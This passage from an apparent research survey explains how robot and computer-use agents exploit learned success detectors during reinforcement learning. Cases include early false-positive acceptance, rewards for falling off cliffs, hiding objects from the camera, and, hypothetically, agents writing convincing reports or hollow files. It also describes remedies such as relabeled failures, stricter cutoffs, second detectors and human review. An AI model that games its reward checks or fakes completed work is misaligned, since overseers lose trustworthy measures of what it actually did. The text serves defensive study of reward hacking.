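On the first two tasks, the new instructions made the slope flatter, which should slow learning if error rates depend only on the outcome. But robots trained with the new instructions did better on both tasks. The most likely reason is that the few false positives under the old instructions were not random, and the robots could learn to trigger them. In the can task, for example, the detector often reported success while the robot was still lifting the can.

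On four tasks in another simulator, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40% over the original ones, and on one task they nearly matched training on the true outcome. A real robot arm learned to put a lid on a pot about as well with the new instruction as with the true outcome. After about 100 attempts, its success rate with the new instruction was 20% higher than with the original. The researchers repeated this experiment three times but tested only one real task.

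The zero false positive rates were measured on the same clips the search used to choose the instructions. Those clips show successful demonstrations at various stages, so they contain unfinished attempts but no failed ones. Some of the instructions also look fragile. One accepts a mug under a coffee machine only if a small green dot is visible near the spout, and another requires a closed box to be lifted off the table, which was not part of the task. These rules happened to fit the demonstrations, and the researchers acknowledge that the method could overfit if lighting or camera positions change.

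Even the measure of true success in the real-arm experiment was an approximation. It counted an attempt as a success if the gripper was close enough to a target position, so a robot that dropped the lid instead of putting it on the pot could have passed by moving its gripper to the right place.

### Do false positives hurt more than false negatives?

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied this question with agents that play games. The games reward agents only for reaching distant goals, so the researchers added rewards for following a list of instructions, such as climbing a ladder.

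One experiment built a perfect reward from the game's internal data and then damaged it in two ways. One version left out x% of the correct rewards. The other kept all of them but added a small one-time reward of 0.1 at places covering x% of the map. The agent did worse with the added rewards than with the missing ones.

The comparison isn't quite even, because x% of a map contains many more places than x% of a short list of goals. The researchers also acknowledge that games with such rare rewards may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

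The theoretical argument is easier to apply elsewhere. A false positive makes an agent overestimate how close it is to its goal, so it returns to the overrated place. It may find more overrated places nearby, and its errors can compound without a fixed limit. A false negative makes the agent underestimate a good place, so it misses a reward but isn't drawn toward anything. The two errors are equal in the reward line because the agent can't choose which mistakes it encounters, but false positives become more harmful once it can.

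Huang and colleagues also trained agents with real learned rewards, which measured how well an agent's play matched the current instruction. These agents scored 41% to 49% lower than an agent rewarded only for exploring new situations. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game, they received rewards even for falling off cliffs.

In *Crafter*, a two-dimensional survival game, the reward models reached about 98% precision on validation data, yet agents trained on them scored roughly half as much as the exploring agent. Part of the gap came from the fixed instructions for *Crafter*, which did not cover what to do when a zombie attacks. But the validation data also came from expert play, and a beginner trained on these rewards gets into situations that an expert never does.

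Preferring false negatives works only up to a point, as the stick task and SOLE-R1's flat scores show.

### One detector that stops, rewards and grades

Some builders train robots inside a world model, a learned simulator that generates video of what the robot's movements would cause. Generated video has no true outcome to check, so a detector has to decide whether the attempt succeeded. In *WMPO* (2025), a small video classifier scores successive clips of the video and accepts the attempt if any score is above a cutoff. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) also ends the attempt at the first accepted clip and discards all later frames.

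If an episode ends as soon as the detector reports success, later frames can't correct a false positive. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, the detector accepts the attempt while the cup is in the air, and the robot drops the cup two seconds later. The drop isn't recorded, so it can't lower the reward, and the training data contains a success that ends in mid-air. The robot also gets no practice at the rest of the task, because its attempts keep ending before it reaches the shelf.

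Training algorithms usually discount later rewards, which makes an early false positive even more attractive. With a typical discount of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.61 at step 50 and 0.22 at step 150. A robot would therefore get nearly three times as much reward for a lift that the detector wrongly accepts at step 50 as for completing the lift at step 150.

During the robot's training, the detector's cutoff for success controls both the reward and the length of the attempt, and builders may have little data for choosing it. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* trained its classifier on ten expert demonstrations, and a cutoff of 0.9 worked well on those same ten. But the classifier accepted almost none of the robot's attempts at that cutoff during the robot's training, so the researchers lowered it to 0.5. The lower cutoff allows more false positives, but without some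 change like this the robot would have received almost no reward.

A learned reward can look more useful than it is when a simulator ends each attempt as soon as the robot truly succeeds, because the length of the attempt then reveals the true outcome. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* avoided this by letting every attempt run to its time limit.

If a detector also grades the agent it trains, nobody can see the exploitation in the results. If the agent with 40% true success switches to the lookalike failure, the builder would see measured success rise steadily from 42% to 60% while true success falls to zero. Schroeder and colleagues could identify exploitation only because their simulators recorded the true outcome alongside the model's scores.

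### Giving the detector the agent's own failures

The most direct remedy is to collect the failures that the detector accepts, label them as failures, and train the detector on them. The labels have to come from another source, such as a person or a simulator, because training a detector on its own outputs only makes it more confident in its mistakes.

Sudhakar and colleagues trained their model on one control program's successes and failures, all from identical starting positions. If the positions had differed, the model might have learned to associate failure with where a cup stood instead of with the movement that knocked it over. When letting the robot fail is impractical, people can stage failures and record them. Training changes how an agent fails, so the builder would have to repeat the process.

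*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* gives some evidence on which stages of the robot's training the detector's data should cover. A detector trained on 5,000 attempts from a single stage, when the robot succeeded about 45% of the time, had low recall later on. Detectors trained on attempts from two stages, with success rates of about 45% and 70%, had high recall. Their false positive rate still grew, however, so failures from later stages may be needed too.

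Artificial failures help less reliably. Huang and colleagues trained their reward models on deliberately mismatched examples, but the agents still found false positives. Tian and colleagues argue that altered successes can't reproduce failures that develop as a robot reacts to its own mistakes. SOLE-R1's results with random movements suggest that artificial failures can still reduce exploitation if the robot physically carries them out.

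### Stricter rewards

Raising a detector's cutoff is easier than retraining it. In *VLAW* (2026), a fine-tuned VLM accepted too many failed attempts when it answered yes or no, so the researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 attempts labeled by humans, the stricter rule produced substantially fewer false positives. That is a small sample, and a higher cutoff doesn't catch failures that the model accepts with near certainty.

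Huang and colleagues combined a strict cutoff with two other changes. The agent receives each reward only once, so it can't collect it again by staying in place. The reward for an instruction also shrinks if the model has recently been accepting that instruction very often:

reward = max(1[score ≥ cutoff] − frequency, 0).

If the model accepted "climb the ladder" in 30% of recent steps, the reward for a new acceptance would be 0.7. This lowers the reward when the detector is easy to satisfy, but it would also lower the reward for something the agent has learned to do well.

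The table shows scores for the simpler of their two reward models. Scores are comparable only within a game.

| Reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | *Crafter* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Learned reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Learned reward with all three changes | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Learned reward with all three changes, plus exploration | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

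In Minigrid, a game about walking to objects in the right order, the changes tripled the score, but the agent still did worse than one that only explored. The learned reward added a lot to exploration in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a little in Minigrid, and made things worse in *Crafter*.

### Checking the agent without its detector

A separate check can reveal that an agent is exploiting its detector before the builder relies on the result, though it can't stop the exploitation. In the robot experiments, the simulator usually provides this check. A builder without a simulator could use a second detector that plays no part in the reward.

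A second detector is less useful the more mistakes it shares with the first. Navasardyan and colleagues found a 28% overlap between detectors' errors. If two detectors err equally often, that means each repeats about 44% of the other's mistakes and would catch the rest. This estimate comes from ordinary attempts, but an agent trained against one VLM may have learned tricks that also work on others, such as hiding an object behind its gripper. The second detector also loses its value if the builder repeatedly chooses training runs by its score.

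People can review a random sample of accepted attempts instead. If a tenth of the accepted attempts exploit the detector, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Most teams can manage to review 30 short videos after each stage of training, but reviewers can be fooled too, as the people judging the robot hand were in 2017. Reviewers should therefore have a view that the agent's detector didn't have, such as one from a second camera.

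A web or desktop agent trained against a judge that reads its final answer could learn to write more convincing reports without doing more of the work. Checking saved files and databases would prevent this. *VeriCUA* showed that such checks reduce false positives for agents that had not trained against them. Training against these checks would be a harder test, because an agent that can write files may learn to produce one that has the expected name and text but is useless to the user.
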